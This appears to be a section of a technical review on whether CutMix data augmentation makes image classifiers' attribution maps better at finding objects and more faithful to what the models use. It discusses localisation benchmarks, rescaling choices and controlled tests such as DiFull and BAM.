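Won, Bae and Kim (2023), in *Analyzing Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Model Interpretability*, the first version of their paper on image mixing, looked inside classifiers without attribution maps. They used a method called Network Dissection, which compares the feature maps of a layer with outlines of things that people can name. For each feature map in the last convolutional layer, it marks the places where the values are in the top 1%. It then compares the marked region $M$ with the region $L$ that a concept such as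 "desk" occupies, over the whole set of images:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

Won and colleagues treated a feature map as a detector for a concept if this overlap exceeded 0.04. They counted how many different concepts each network could detect. The CutMix network had detectors for more objects than the ordinary ResNet-50, but for fewer parts, materials and colours.

If CutMix taught networks to use more parts of an object, one might have expected more part detectors. Perhaps the CutMix network combines parts into detectors for whole objects, which would fit its larger number of object detectors. But the comparison covers only one trained network per method, and a network can represent a part across several feature maps without any one of them passing the threshold. The count also shows only that a detector exists, not how the network uses it. A network may use a desk detector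 to recognise offices, or to recognise computers from their background.

### Differences between classes and changes in confidence

Lee, Lee and Kim (2023), in *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation Are Class Dependent*, trained five ResNet-50 networks per method on ImageNet. CutMix raised average accuracy from 76.89% to 78.52%, but recall, the share of a class's images that the network gets right, fell in 225 of the 1,000 classes, compared with 332 for Mixup. The average fall in the 225 classes was 2 points, which is one of the 50 validation images in each class, so some of these falls are probably due to chance.

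The losses were larger in the smallest network that Lee and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, where CutMix lowered recall in 21 of 100 classes by an average of 7.4 points. The network's confidence also dropped further in those classes than in the others. Lee and colleagues found no simple property of a class that predicts whether CutMix will lower its recall. Leaving some training images unmixed reduced the number of affected classes in every CutMix experiment and raised average accuracy. These results make it doubtful that CutMix has the same effect on reliance in every class, although none of them measures reliance.

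One of Landgraf and Ulrich's street-scene networks had an accuracy score of 0.743 both with and without CutMix, but the share of wrongly labelled pixels that fell in the more uncertain half of the image rose from 0.731 to 0.838 with CutMix. Landgraf and Ulrich call this an improvement in reliability, meaning that the network's confidence is a better guide to its errors. The result doesn't show which parts of the scene the network used, but it does mean that a smaller drop in a class score when someone covers a region may partly reflect a change in confidence.

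### Evidence on ignoring the background

The most direct way to test for the third meaning is to keep the object and replace the background. *MiMu* (2025) uses backgrounds from randomly chosen classes and treats poor accuracy on the altered images as a sign that a network relies on background. In the contrastive-learning experiments described earlier, CutMix slightly increased the drop in accuracy on such images. That result may not carry over to ordinary classifiers, but it does not support the idea that CutMix makes networks ignore the background.

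CutMix might fail to make a classifier rely on more of the object because its patches can include background as well as the object. A rectangle that contains a locomotive, for example, often contains some rails too, and CutMix pastes both into the new image. Two later methods change the cutting to prevent this. *BackMix* (2025) masks the object in one image and pastes pieces of the remaining background into another. *OFBD* (2026) keeps a region that contains the object and fills the rest of the frame from a different image.

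A network that stopped using the rails might turn to another cue outside the object. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) give the example of ImageNet's volleyball class, which a network can recognise by the background or by other objects that appear with the ball. They warn that reducing a network's use of one shortcut can increase its use of others. A test of CutMix would therefore have to vary the background and the accompanying objects separately, and compare their effects with the effect of covering the object itself.

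## Whether attribution maps find the object better after CutMix

If CutMix makes a classifier rely on more of the object, its attribution maps should also fall more on the object. Researchers can test this by comparing the maps with hand-drawn boxes or outlines. Yun and colleagues made the first such comparison for CutMix in 2019, using weakly supervised object localisation.

### How a heatmap becomes a box

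Yun and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet and enlarged the last feature maps from 7 by 7 cells to 14 by 14, which makes the class activation map finer. They then trained the networks further, with or without CutMix, using only class labels.

To turn a CAM into a box, they kept the parts of the map above 15% of its highest value and drew the tightest box around the largest connected region. The *top-1 localisation accuracy* is the share of images for which the network predicts the right class and the box has an intersection over union above 0.5 with the true box.

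Suppose a bird fills a box of 100 by 100 pixels, but the map is bright only on its head and breast, which gives a box of 60 by 80 pixels inside the true one. The overlap is 4,800 / 10,000 = 0.48, so the image fails. If the bright area extended slightly further down the body and the box grew to 60 by 90 pixels, the overlap would be 0.54 and the image would pass. A network that uses more of the bird should therefore do better on this test.

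Yun and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and VGG, an older convolutional network, on ImageNet and CUB, which contains over 11,000 photographs of 200 kinds of bird.

| Training | ResNet-50, birds | ResNet-50, ImageNet | VGG, birds | VGG, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.41% | 46.30% | 37.12% | 42.73% |
| Mixup | 49.30% | 45.84% | 41.73% | 42.54% |
| Cutout | 52.78% | 46.69% | 44.83% | 43.13% |
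| CutMix | 54.81% | 47.25% | 52.53% | 43.45% |

CutMix has the highest score in every column. The gains are large on birds (5.4 points for ResNet-50 and 15.4 for VGG) but below one point on ImageNet.

Better classification could explain the ImageNet gain without any change in the maps. CutMix raised the accuracy of an ImageNet ResNet-50 from 76.32% to 78.60%. If the localisation networks had the same accuracies, the ordinary one drew a correct box for 46.30 / 76.32, or 60.7%, of the images it classified correctly. At that rate, the CutMix network would score 0.607 × 78.60 = 47.7%, slightly more than the 47.25% it reached. The localisation networks had extra training and a finer grid, so their accuracies may differ, but we can't conclude much about the maps from a gain of about one point.

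This explanation is less plausible for birds. Classification accuracy would have to rise by a relative 11%, for example from 75% to 83%, to produce the ResNet-50 gain alone, and by over 40% to produce the VGG gain.

The 15% cut-off is another possible explanation. Suppose two networks both give a bird's head a value of 1 and its body 0.5, but one gives the tail 0.12 and the other 0.20. Both maps rank the parts in the same order. A 15% cut-off leaves the tail out of the first box but includes it in the second, whereas a 10% cut-off would produce the same box for both. A fixed cut-off can favour one network over another whose map is just as good.

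### A re-evaluation with equal tuning

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), three of whom had also helped to develop CutMix, repeated the comparison under stricter rules in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*. They noticed that researchers in this field often chose their cut-offs and other settings using images with known object positions, sometimes the test images themselves. This gives each method information that weak supervision is supposed to exclude, and some methods benefit from it more than others.

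Their protocol divides each dataset into training images with class labels only, a small held-out set with boxes or outlines, and a test set. The held-out set has 10 images per class for ImageNet, about 5 for CUB and 25 for OpenImages, a collection of everyday photographs from which they took 100 classes. They try 30 random combinations of settings for each method, network and dataset. They then evaluate the combination that does best on the held-out set on the test set. For CutMix, the settings include the typical patch size and how often to mix images.

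Choe and colleagues also changed the scoring. They always use the map for the true class, whatever the network predicts, so that better classification can't raise the score directly. On ImageNet they try every cut-off and report the box accuracy at the best one, averaged over required overlaps of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For birds and OpenImages they compare the map with the object's outline pixel by pixel. At a cut-off $\tau$,

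$$\text{precision}(\tau) = \frac{|\{s \ge \tau\} \cap T|}{|\{s \ge \tau\}|}, \qquad \text{recall}(\tau) = \frac{|\{s \ge \tau\} \cap T|}{|T|}$$

Here $s$ is the map's value at a pixel, and $T$ is the set of object pixels in all test images of a class. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie on the object, and recall is the share of the object that the map highlights. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over classes. It would be 100% if every object pixel had a higher value than every background pixel.

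They tested VGG, ResNet-50 and a third convolutional network, Inception, and averaged the results:

| Source of the map | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blob in the centre of every image | 48.9 | 55.9 | 46.7 |
| CAM, ordinary training | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 |
| CAM, CutMix training | 62.2 | 69.8 | 60.1 |
| Network trained on the held-out positions | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 |

On average, CutMix scored below ordinary training on all three datasets, by 0.2, 1.0 and 0.4 points. It scored higher in only two of the nine combinations of network and dataset, by 0.5 points with Inception on ImageNet and by 0.8 with ResNet-50 on birds. The other methods that Choe and colleagues tested on all three datasets also had lower averages than plain CAM, by more than CutMix did.

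The blob is the same round patch of heat in the centre of every photograph. It reaches more than three quarters of CAM's score because photographers tend to put objects in the centre. The network in the last row was trained on the held-out boxes or outlines to separate objects from background. With one annotated image per class, it beat CAM on birds and OpenImages, and with three, it also beat CAM on ImageNet. Neither the blob nor this network explains a classifier's decision, so a method can get a respectable localisation score without being faithful to any classifier.

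When Choe and colleagues also scored their networks in the older way, which requires both the right class and a good box, the large gain on birds did not reappear. Their ordinary ResNet-50 reached 56.1% on birds, and their CutMix network reached 54.5%. The ordinary network even beat the 54.81% that Yun and colleagues had reported with CutMix, so better settings improved it more than CutMix had appeared to.

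The new protocol may put CutMix at some disadvantage, though, because CutMix tends to need long training. To keep the budgets equal, Choe and colleagues trained for 50 passes through the bird images and 10 through ImageNet, compared with 600 and 20 in the 2019 experiments. The results show that CutMix doesn't help localisation with short training, but it might still help with longer training.

### The dispute over rescaling

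The values in a class activation map differ greatly in size from one photograph to another, so researchers have to rescale each map before applying the same cut-off to all of them. In *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021), Kim, Choe and colleagues, including CutMix's lead author Sangdoo Yun, argue that the rescaling used in the re-evaluation hid real differences between training methods.

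In most of their comparisons, Choe and colleagues used *min-max* rescaling, which subtracts the lowest value in the map and divides by the range, so that every map runs from 0 to 1. With this method, one very negative cell can raise the rescaled value of the whole background. For example, if a map's highest value is 0.4, its lowest is −0.1 and its background cells are at 0, the background becomes 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. If a single cell then drops to −0.4 and nothing else changes, the background becomes 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. A cut-off that suits other photographs will then select nearly the whole frame.

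*Max* rescaling avoids this by dividing by the highest value only, which leaves the background at 0 in both cases. Kim and colleagues also tried an earlier method that replaces the highest value with the 90th percentile, and proposed their own, *inferior value removal*. It subtracts a chosen percentile of the map's values instead of the minimum, so one extreme cell has little effect. They chose the percentile using the held-out images.

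Each cell of this table gives the score for ordinary training, then the score for CutMix, averaged over the same three networks. For birds, Kim and colleagues measured box accuracy instead of scoring the maps against outlines.

| Rescaling | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 62.36 → 62.20 | 61.13 → 60.83 | 60.01 → 59.45 |
| Max | 63.50 → 63.39 | 62.37 → 64.14 | 61.37 → 61.32 |
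| 90th percentile as maximum | 63.57 → 63.30 | 60.23 → 59.90 | 57.21 → 57.10 |
| Inferior value removal | 64.18 → 63.84 | 64.29 → 66.80 | 60.62 → 60.36 |

On ImageNet and OpenImages, CutMix scores slightly lower under all four kinds of rescaling. On birds it leads under two of them, by 1.8 and 2.5 points, mostly because of VGG. With inferior value removal, CutMix raises VGG's score on birds by 6.3 points, Inception's by 1.0 and ResNet-50's by 0.3. Choe and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they tried max rescaling. CutMix was 1.1 points ahead on birds, with a gain of 3.3 for VGG, and 0.2 ahead over all three datasets.

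Kim and colleagues suggest that birds are different because all the classes look alike. A classifier that has to tell one species from another learns the few details that distinguish them and gains little from using the wings and body shape that all birds share. A method that makes it use other parts can therefore help more on birds than on ImageNet, where the whole shape of an object often helps to identify it. This explanation fits the original motivation for CutMix and would explain why Yun and colleagues also saw much larger gains on birds, but not why VGG benefits so much more than the other two networks.

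Both groups found that CutMix does not make a CAM better at finding the object in everyday photographs. The choice of rescaling matters more, changing the ordinary network's ImageNet score by up to 1.8 points, while CutMix changes it by at most 0.34. Rescaling happens after the network has run, so these larger differences do not come from what the network learned.

### Ducks and water

Choe and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why better training on class labels may not be enough. Their example is a duck on a lake. They imagine an ideal map that gives each patch of the image exactly the probability of "duck" given what the patch shows. The map can separate the duck from the lake only if every part of the duck is at least as strong a sign of the class as every kind of background. For feet and water, this means

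$$\frac{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{feet})}{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{water})} \ge 1$$

If 40% of webbed-foot patches come from duck photographs (geese and swans have webbed feet too) and 60% of water patches do, the ratio between them is 0.67. Any cut-off low enough to include the feet will also include the water. The map accurately reflects the dataset's statistics, but no cut-off will give a correct outline of the duck.

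They propose changing the data instead, by collecting more photographs with prominent feet or adding photographs of water without ducks. CutMix does neither. It may paste a piece of lake next to a locomotive, but because of ghost labels the piece can still count towards "duck", so the association between water and ducks stays roughly the same.

### Measuring heat instead of boxes

A box discards most of the information in a heatmap. Won and colleagues describe two maps with the same outline, one hottest on the object and the other coolest there, that produce the same box. To take the values into account, they compared CutMix with ordinary training using two other measures.

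The *energy pointing game* asks what share of a map's total heat lies inside the true box:

$$\text{Energy} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j) \in \text{box}} L_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j) \in \text{box}} L_{ij} + \sum_{(i,j) \notin \text{box}} L_{ij}}$$

where $L_{ij}$ is the value of the map at pixel $(i,j)$. A map with the same heat everywhere scores the box's share of the image, so a box that covers 30% of the photograph gives it 0.30.

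The *effective heat ratio* divides the heat inside the box by the number of pixels, anywhere in the image, that exceed a threshold $\tau$. It repeats this for many thresholds between 0 and 1:

$$\text{Heat ratio} = \sum_{\tau} \frac{\sum_{(i,j) \in \text{box}} L_{ij}}{|\{(i,j) : L_{ij} > \tau\}|}$$

Won and colleagues report the result as an area under the curve over all thresholds, which also depends on how concentrated the heat is. A large, faint region adds many pixels to the count at low thresholds but little heat to the numerator.

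They used one ResNet-50 per training method, with weights that the method's inventors had released. The accuracies of the ordinary and CutMix networks match those in the 2019 comparison. They drew 2,000 test photographs at random from ImageNet's validation set, using only those in which the object's box covered between 10% and 50% of the image, since almost any map scores well when the object fills the frame. The classification also had to be correct, with a score above 0.6.

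The second condition removes the advantage that a better classifier has in top-1 localisation accuracy, but it restricts the test to photographs that are fairly easy to classify. A score of 0.6 may also mean something different for a network trained on mixed labels, which tends to be less confident. If each network had its own selection of photographs, the CutMix selection could contain easier ones.

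Averaged over five attribution methods, the ordinary model had an energy score of 0.559 and a heat ratio of 0.326, compared with 0.500 and 0.301 for the CutMix model. Of the six networks in the study, the ordinary model had the lowest classification accuracy but the highest average on both measures.

A map can do better than another on boxes but worse on energy. For example, a photograph might be divided into 10 by 10 cells, with a true box of 6 by 6 cells. One map has a heat of 1 in a 4 by 4 block within the box and 0 elsewhere. The other has a heat of 1 in an 8 by 8 block that contains the whole box.

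| | Narrow map | Wide map |
|---|---|---|
| Heat inside the box | 16 | 36 |
| Heat outside the box | 0 | 28 |
| Overlap of estimated and true box | 16 / 36 = 0.44 | 36 / 64 = 0.56 |
| Energy score | 16 / 16 = 1.00 | 36 / 64 = 0.56 |

Only the wide map passes the box test, which requires an overlap above 0.5, but the narrow map scores much higher on energy. The wide map has more heat on the object, but only 20 of its 48 extra units of heat fall inside the box.

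Won and colleagues saw this in their example maps from information-bottleneck attribution. Networks trained on mixed images had wider maps, with more heat on the object and often more on the background around it. The extra width may accurately reflect what these networks use, or it may be a fault in the maps, and neither localisation measure can distinguish the two.

### One method behind most of the drop

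The average over five attribution methods hides large differences between them. Each cell again gives the ordinary model first and CutMix second.

| Attribution method | Energy | Heat ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.549 → 0.521 | 0.484 → 0.474 |
| Information-bottleneck attribution | 0.637 → 0.560 | 0.449 → 0.417 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.494 → 0.493 | 0.255 → 0.273 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.465 → 0.441 | 0.187 → 0.174 |
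| Guided backpropagation | 0.651 → 0.485 | 0.254 → 0.167 |
| Average of all five | 0.559 → 0.500 | 0.326 → 0.301 |
| Average without guided backpropagation | 0.536 → 0.504 | 0.344 → 0.335 |

Guided backpropagation accounts for 56% of the total drop in the energy score and 70% of the total drop in the heat ratio. Without it, the energy score falls by about 0.03 instead of 0.06, and the heat ratio by less than 0.01. SmoothGrad shows no real change in the energy score and a small improvement in the heat ratio.

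Guided backpropagation is the oddest of the five methods because it modifies the gradients. Choe and colleagues, who also tested it as a way of finding objects, suspect that it highlights edges instead of explaining the decision. So a large drop in its score may reflect how the modified gradients interact with the weights of a CutMix network more than where the network's evidence lies.

Leaving out guided backpropagation also changes how the training methods rank. PixMix, which blends photographs with fractals and other patterns, has an average energy score of 0.524, well above CutMix. Without guided backpropagation, PixMix drops to 0.491 and CutMix is ahead with 0.504. RecursiveMix, an extension of CutMix that pastes in images which are already spliced, had a higher energy score than the ordinary model on Grad-CAM maps, at 0.569. Its average heat ratio without guided backpropagation is 0.349,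 slightly above the ordinary model's 0.344. So training methods that cut and paste images do not always make maps miss the object.

CutMix did not raise the energy score for any of the five methods in the table. The best result was no change, whereas the score should have risen if the second step of the argument were correct.

### How much maps vary between training runs

Won and colleagues give standard errors of 0.003 to 0.004 for most of these energy scores. The drop of 0.028 for Grad-CAM is about five times the standard error of the difference, so it is very unlikely to be due to their choice of photographs. But these errors only measure variation between images for a fixed network. Retraining from a different random starting point would change the network's weights, and probably its maps somewhat. With one network per method, we can't know how much of the drop would remain after retraining.

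Dorneles, Garcia and Carbonera (2025) come closer to measuring this in *An Approach Based on Class Activation Maps*. They trained EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with seven kinds of augmentation, including CutMix, colour changes, blurring and random cropping. They repeated the training for each kind with three random seeds. For each of the 10,000 test images, they compared every augmented network's Grad-CAM map pixel by pixel with that of an ordinary network.

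For all seven augmentations, the median correlation with the ordinary map was below 0.5, and the correlation was negative for a sizeable number of images. The maps agreed least on the highest-scoring pixels: for every augmentation, the overlap shrank as Dorneles and colleagues narrowed the comparison from the top 20% of pixels to the top 5%. They found no clear difference between the augmentations in how much the maps changed, although blurring an image and splicing it with another are very different operations.

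Much of the change may come simply from training a different network, whatever the augmentation. Dorneles and colleagues can't confirm this because they trained the ordinary network only once, so they couldn't measure how much maps differ between two runs without augmentation. All the augmented networks were trained on twice as many images as the ordinary one, which could have changed their maps in similar ways. Each map was also for the class that its own network predicted, so some pairs of maps explain different predictions.

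The study's version of CutMix is also incomplete, because it pastes in the patch but keeps the first image's label. The results therefore provide little evidence about CutMix as people normally use it.

Individual maps can change a lot while the average over 2,000 images changes little, because a shift towards the object in one photograph can cancel a shift away from it in another. The five-run experiment by Harris and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much such averages vary. The average total heat in their Grad-CAM maps varied by a few per cent between runs. The Grad-CAM energy score drops by about 5% after CutMix. These are different quantities from different datasets, but the comparison suggests that retraining could plausibly account for a good part of such a small drop. The 26% drop for guided backpropagation is much harder to explain this way.

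A proper test would train several ordinary and several CutMix networks and treat each network, instead of each image, as one observation. Until someone does this for the energy score, the small declines for Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients are weak evidence that CutMix worsens localisation. They are somewhat better evidence against a large improvement, since the re-evaluations on everyday photographs, which used three architectures and separately trained networks, also found no large improvement.

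### Vision transformers

Won and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with TokenMixup instead of CutMix. A transformer turns each tile of the image into a list of numbers called a token. TokenMixup mixes these tokens, choosing them by their importance to the network. The horizontal version combines tokens from two images. The vertical version uses tokens of the same image from earlier layers, so it doesn't mix images.

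| Training of ViT-B/16 | Energy | Heat ratio | Energy, Grad-CAM only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without TokenMixup | 0.432 | 0.198 | 0.501 |
| Horizontal | 0.408 | 0.183 | 0.420 |
| Vertical | 0.416 | 0.190 | 0.460 |
| Both | 0.405 | 0.181 | 0.415 |

The first two columns of scores are averages over four attribution methods, excluding information-bottleneck attribution. All three versions lowered both averages. The drop here comes mainly from Grad-CAM, while the energy score for guided backpropagation hardly changed, from 0.363 to between 0.363 and 0.366. On the convolutional network, the drop was small for Grad-CAM and very large for guided backpropagation. Which method's maps get worse evidently depends on the architecture, the kind of mixing, or both.

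The network without TokenMixup used published weights, while the other three were trained for 30 more passes after pretraining and fine-tuning. Some of the drop could come from that extra training rather than the mixing. TokenMixup also chooses its tokens by importance, whereas CutMix cuts its rectangles at random, so the result is weak evidence of how CutMix affects a transformer's maps.

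## Why a map on the object can still misreport what the model uses

CutMix did not reliably move heat onto the object. Even if it had, the maps would have become more accurate only if the third step of the argument held, that a map that falls on the object shows more accurately what the model relies on. Whether this is true depends on what the model relies on, which a box drawn around the object does not show.

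### A classifier that recognises boats by the water

*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to compare a deep network with a Fisher-vector classifier, an older kind of model that works from statistics of small image patterns. LRP produces a heatmap by passing the class score backwards through a model and dividing it among the inputs at each stage. On a photograph of a boat, the deep network's heatmap was brightest on the boat, but the Fisher-vector classifier's was brightest on the water below it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) reports that the Fisher-vector classifier predicted boats from water in almost all samples. Such a classifier can do well on a test set of boats at sea and fail on a boat on a trailer, an example from *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

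This evidence comes largely from heatmaps, so it depends on the maps being right. Suppose one classifier relies on the boat and another on the water, and we have the same two candidate maps for each. One map puts 80% of its heat inside the box around the boat, and the other puts 10% there. Their energy scores are 0.80 and 0.10, whichever classifier they are meant to explain.

| | Map highlights the boat (score 0.80) | Map highlights the water (score 0.10) |
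|---|---|---|
| Model relies on the boat | True map, high score | False map, low score |
| Model relies on the water | False map, high score | True map, low score |

The score ranks the faithful map higher in the top row but lower in the bottom row. Anyone who picks the higher-scoring map for the water classifier will therefore pick the unfaithful one and have no warning about the trailer.

A few predictions of this kind are enough to mislead a comparison. If a classifier relies on the boat in 90% of photographs and on the water in the rest, a perfectly faithful method averages 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.73. A method that always highlights the boat scores higher, averaging 0.80, although it uses no information from the classifier. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about overlap scores, noting that a map can match the annotated region perfectly and still be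 unfaithful. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, therefore treat localisation and faithfulness as complementary measures that cannot replace each other.

Training can also change where a map points without clearly changing how faithfully it shows what the model uses. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained networks to tell three kinds of brain tumour apart. They added a training objective that rewards consistent Grad-CAM maps, so that flipping a scan also flips its map. The hottest pixel then fell inside the tumour in 36.0% of scans, up from 27.2%, and the share of heat inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%. On three faithfulness tests that remove or restore parts of the scan, one score improved, one got worse and one stayed the same.

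The differences on those tests were small compared with the variation between the five splits of the data, so a modest gain in faithfulness remains possible. The low localisation scores are also hard to interpret. For pituitary tumours, both networks were more than 94% accurate, yet the hottest pixel fell inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of scans. Earlier work showed that information outside the tumour can reveal its type in this dataset, so some of the maps that missed the tumour may have correctly shown what the network used.

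### Making the background useless

Localisation is fair evidence of faithfulness when the experimenter knows which pixels could have influenced the output, because attribution to any other pixel is then an error, regardless of what people expect the model to use.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with artificial images. They placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds for all six classes come from the same collection, so they can't help a network tell the classes apart. The networks reached about 99% accuracy on test images with new backgrounds. Domeniconi and colleagues treat the outline of the shape as the correct map.

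That is reasonable for judging heat on the background, but less so for judging heat within the shape. A network might recognise a triangle from one corner, in which case a map of the corner would be more faithful than a map of the whole triangle. An uninformative background can still affect the output, for example if a detail in it resembles a circle. Photographs rarely offer this much control, since some bird species in ImageNet may appear only against trees.

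### The grid pointing game

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, used ordinary photographs without boxes. They placed nine images of different classes in a 3 by 3 grid, gave the whole grid to the network and computed a map for each class in it. The score for class $c$ is the share of positive heat that falls in the cell containing its image:

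$$s_c = \frac{\sum_{p \in I_c} A_c^+(p)}{\sum_{k}\sum_{p \in I_k} A_c^+(p)}$$

Here $A_c^+(p)$ is the positive heat at pixel $p$ in the map for class $c$, and $I_k$ is the cell that holds the image of class $k$. A perfect map scores 1. A map that spreads its heat evenly over an $n$ by $n$ grid scores $1/n^2$, or about 0.11 for nine cells.

Scoring maps on a grid of images removes the penalty for a map that correctly shows the model relying on the water around a boat. If one cell contains a boat at sea and the others contain a dog, a teapot and so on, the water lies in the boat's cell, so heat on the water counts as correct, just like heat on the boat.

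The test requires images that the network classifies confidently on their own, because a map can't be expected to highlight evidence that the network doesn't recognise. It also assumes that no other cell contains evidence for the class. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, by Rao, Böhle and Schiele, shows how this assumption can fail, using a grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners. The network classifies each photograph correctly on its own, but in the grid, features of the second dog also raise the score for the first dog's breed. A map that correctly highlights both dogs therefore loses points.

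### Cutting the connections between cells

Rao and colleagues devised a setting called DiFull ("fully disconnected") to prevent such influence. They pass each cell through the convolutional layers separately and give it its own final classification stage. The output for the top-left cell then can't depend on any other cell, so any heat outside that cell in its map is false.

Each test input was a 2 by 2 grid of photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, with two images of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners. An attribution method that merely finds features of the class will highlight both corners, even though only one of them can affect the output being explained.

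*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), an extended version of the study, tested seven convolutional networks. The table shows the results with each method applied at its usual layer.

| Attribution method | Result in DiFull | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients | Pass, almost perfectly | The gradient is zero in disconnected cells |
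| Occlusion, which covers one small area at a time | Passes | Covering a disconnected cell changes nothing |
| Layer-CAM, which weights each location separately | Avoids the repeated-class error | It does not average gradients over the grid |
| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM, Score-CAM | Fail | They highlight both images of the repeated class |
| RISE, which covers many random areas at once | Performs poorly | Pixels under the same mask share the credit |

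LRP also passed with the settings that Rao and colleagues mainly used. But they point out that LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. Someone could rewrite a network so that LRP highlights pixels with no influence on the output.

Grad-CAM can highlight the wrong object because it averages gradients across locations. Suppose a 2×2 feature map responds to dog faces and has a value of 10 on each of two dogs, one of which is in the top-left cell. The gradient of the top-left output with respect to this feature map is 0.4 in the top-left cell and 0 in the other three. Grad-CAM averages these to 0.1 and multiplies the whole feature map by the result, which puts a heat of 1 on each dog. Half the heat is therefore in a cell that the output can't depend on. Multiplying each location by its own gradient would give 4 for the top-left dog and 0 for the other.

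I think this failure is weaker evidence against Grad-CAM on single photographs than it seems. A ResNet averages its last feature maps directly over the whole image, so every location has the same gradient, as Rao and colleagues note in their supplement. Grad-CAM therefore loses no information when it averages the gradients. The error in the example arises because DiFull gives each cell a separate output, which makes the gradients unequal.

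Passing DiFull is not strong evidence of accuracy either. Pixel-level gradient maps passed almost perfectly, but in the ordinary grid game they put positive heat outside the right cell nearly as often as inside it. DiFull also doesn't measure where the heat lies within the right cell. If a classifier recognises boats by the water, a map highlighting the boat and a map highlighting the water would both score 1. Rao and colleagues therefore call a good DiFull score necessary but not sufficient.

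### Why grids may favour CutMix

A grid of photographs resembles a CutMix image because both have straight seams between pictures of different classes. A CutMix-trained network may therefore be better at separating evidence for one class from a neighbouring picture of another. It could then do better in the grid pointing game even if its maps of single photographs were no more accurate than an ordinary model's. This is an inference, since neither Böhle and colleagues nor Rao and colleagues compared networks trained with and without CutMix.

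DiFull should remove most of this advantage, because the convolutional layers never process a seam. The choice of photographs would still be a problem in both tests, because a 99% confidence cut-off might leave the less confident CutMix network with easier photographs, as with the energy scores. Böhle and colleagues argue that choosing confidently classified images favours no attribution method, because every method is tested on the same network and images, but that argument doesn't cover a comparison between networks. A fair comparison would use only photographs that pass the cut-off for both networks.

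### One image with two labels

Telling object from background within a single picture requires a different design. Yang and Kim (2019) built one, BAM, in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They cut out objects of ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them at random positions into scenes of ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each object class appears in each scene class in 1,000 images. They then trained two networks on the same 100,000 images, one to name the object and the other to name the scene.

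They checked what each network relied on without using any heatmap:

| Test images | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene replaced by grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Object removed | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing among ten classes gives about 10% accuracy. The object network evidently depends on the object, and the scene network on the scene. A faithful method should therefore highlight the dog more strongly when explaining the object network than when explaining the scene network. Scoring maps against a box around the dog would give the same dog-shaped map a high score for both networks.

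Yang and Kim measure the difference with a *model contrast score*:

$$\text{MCS} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}})$$

where $G(f)$ is the average heat on the object over images that network $f$ classifies correctly. Subtracting matters because a method that never highlights anything would otherwise look excellent on the scene network. Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the heatmap methods they tested.

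They also varied how useful the object was to the network. In one set of images, a dog appeared in every bamboo forest and in no other scene. Removing it lowered a scene network's accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in all ten kinds of scene, removing them lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's heat on the dog closely followed these drops in accuracy. Guided backpropagation changed very little and kept showing the dog's edges, even though it scores almost perfectly on DiFull.

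These results concern relative reliance, measured on artificial images, and Yang and Kim warn that success on such images doesn't guarantee correct maps of real photographs. Still, the results give some reason to trust that Grad-CAM will show a large difference between relying on an object and relying on its surroundings.

### BAM after training with CutMix

Won and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on BAM with four methods. SaliencyMix is a variant of CutMix that takes patches from eye-catching parts of the image.

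| Accuracy | Ordinary | CutMix | SaliencyMix | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object | 87.49% | 89.59% | 89.36% | 88.58% |
| Naming the scene | 94.27% | 94.67% | 94.17% | 93.79% |

They then looked at Grad-CAM maps of correctly classified images. The object networks' maps generally located the object well. The scene networks' maps were less convincing because they also strongly highlighted the object. Won and colleagues single out Mixup, whose scene maps concentrated heavily on the object, and doubt that such maps meaningfully explain the scene prediction. They describe no separate problem with CutMix or SaliencyMix.

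The evidence is a few example images. Won and colleagues don't report a model contrast score, which would have shown whether the pattern holds across the dataset and whether CutMix differs from ordinary training. They also don't report accuracy after removing the objects or scenes. An object that is equally common in every scene helps little in classifying scenes, so the heat on the object is probably false. But without the removal check, we can't rule out that mixing images changed what the network used.

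### What the third step needs

Heat on the object is evidence that a map is accurate only if the network relied on the object in that photograph. For a photograph of a boat on water, an experimenter could check this by covering the boat and the water separately, or replacing each with something plausible, and measuring how far the "boat" score falls. A comparison between CutMix and ordinary training would be fair only if the boat affected the score much more than the water did in both networks. Otherwise, scoring maps by the heat inside the boat's bounding box would favour accurate maps from one network and inaccurate maps from the other.

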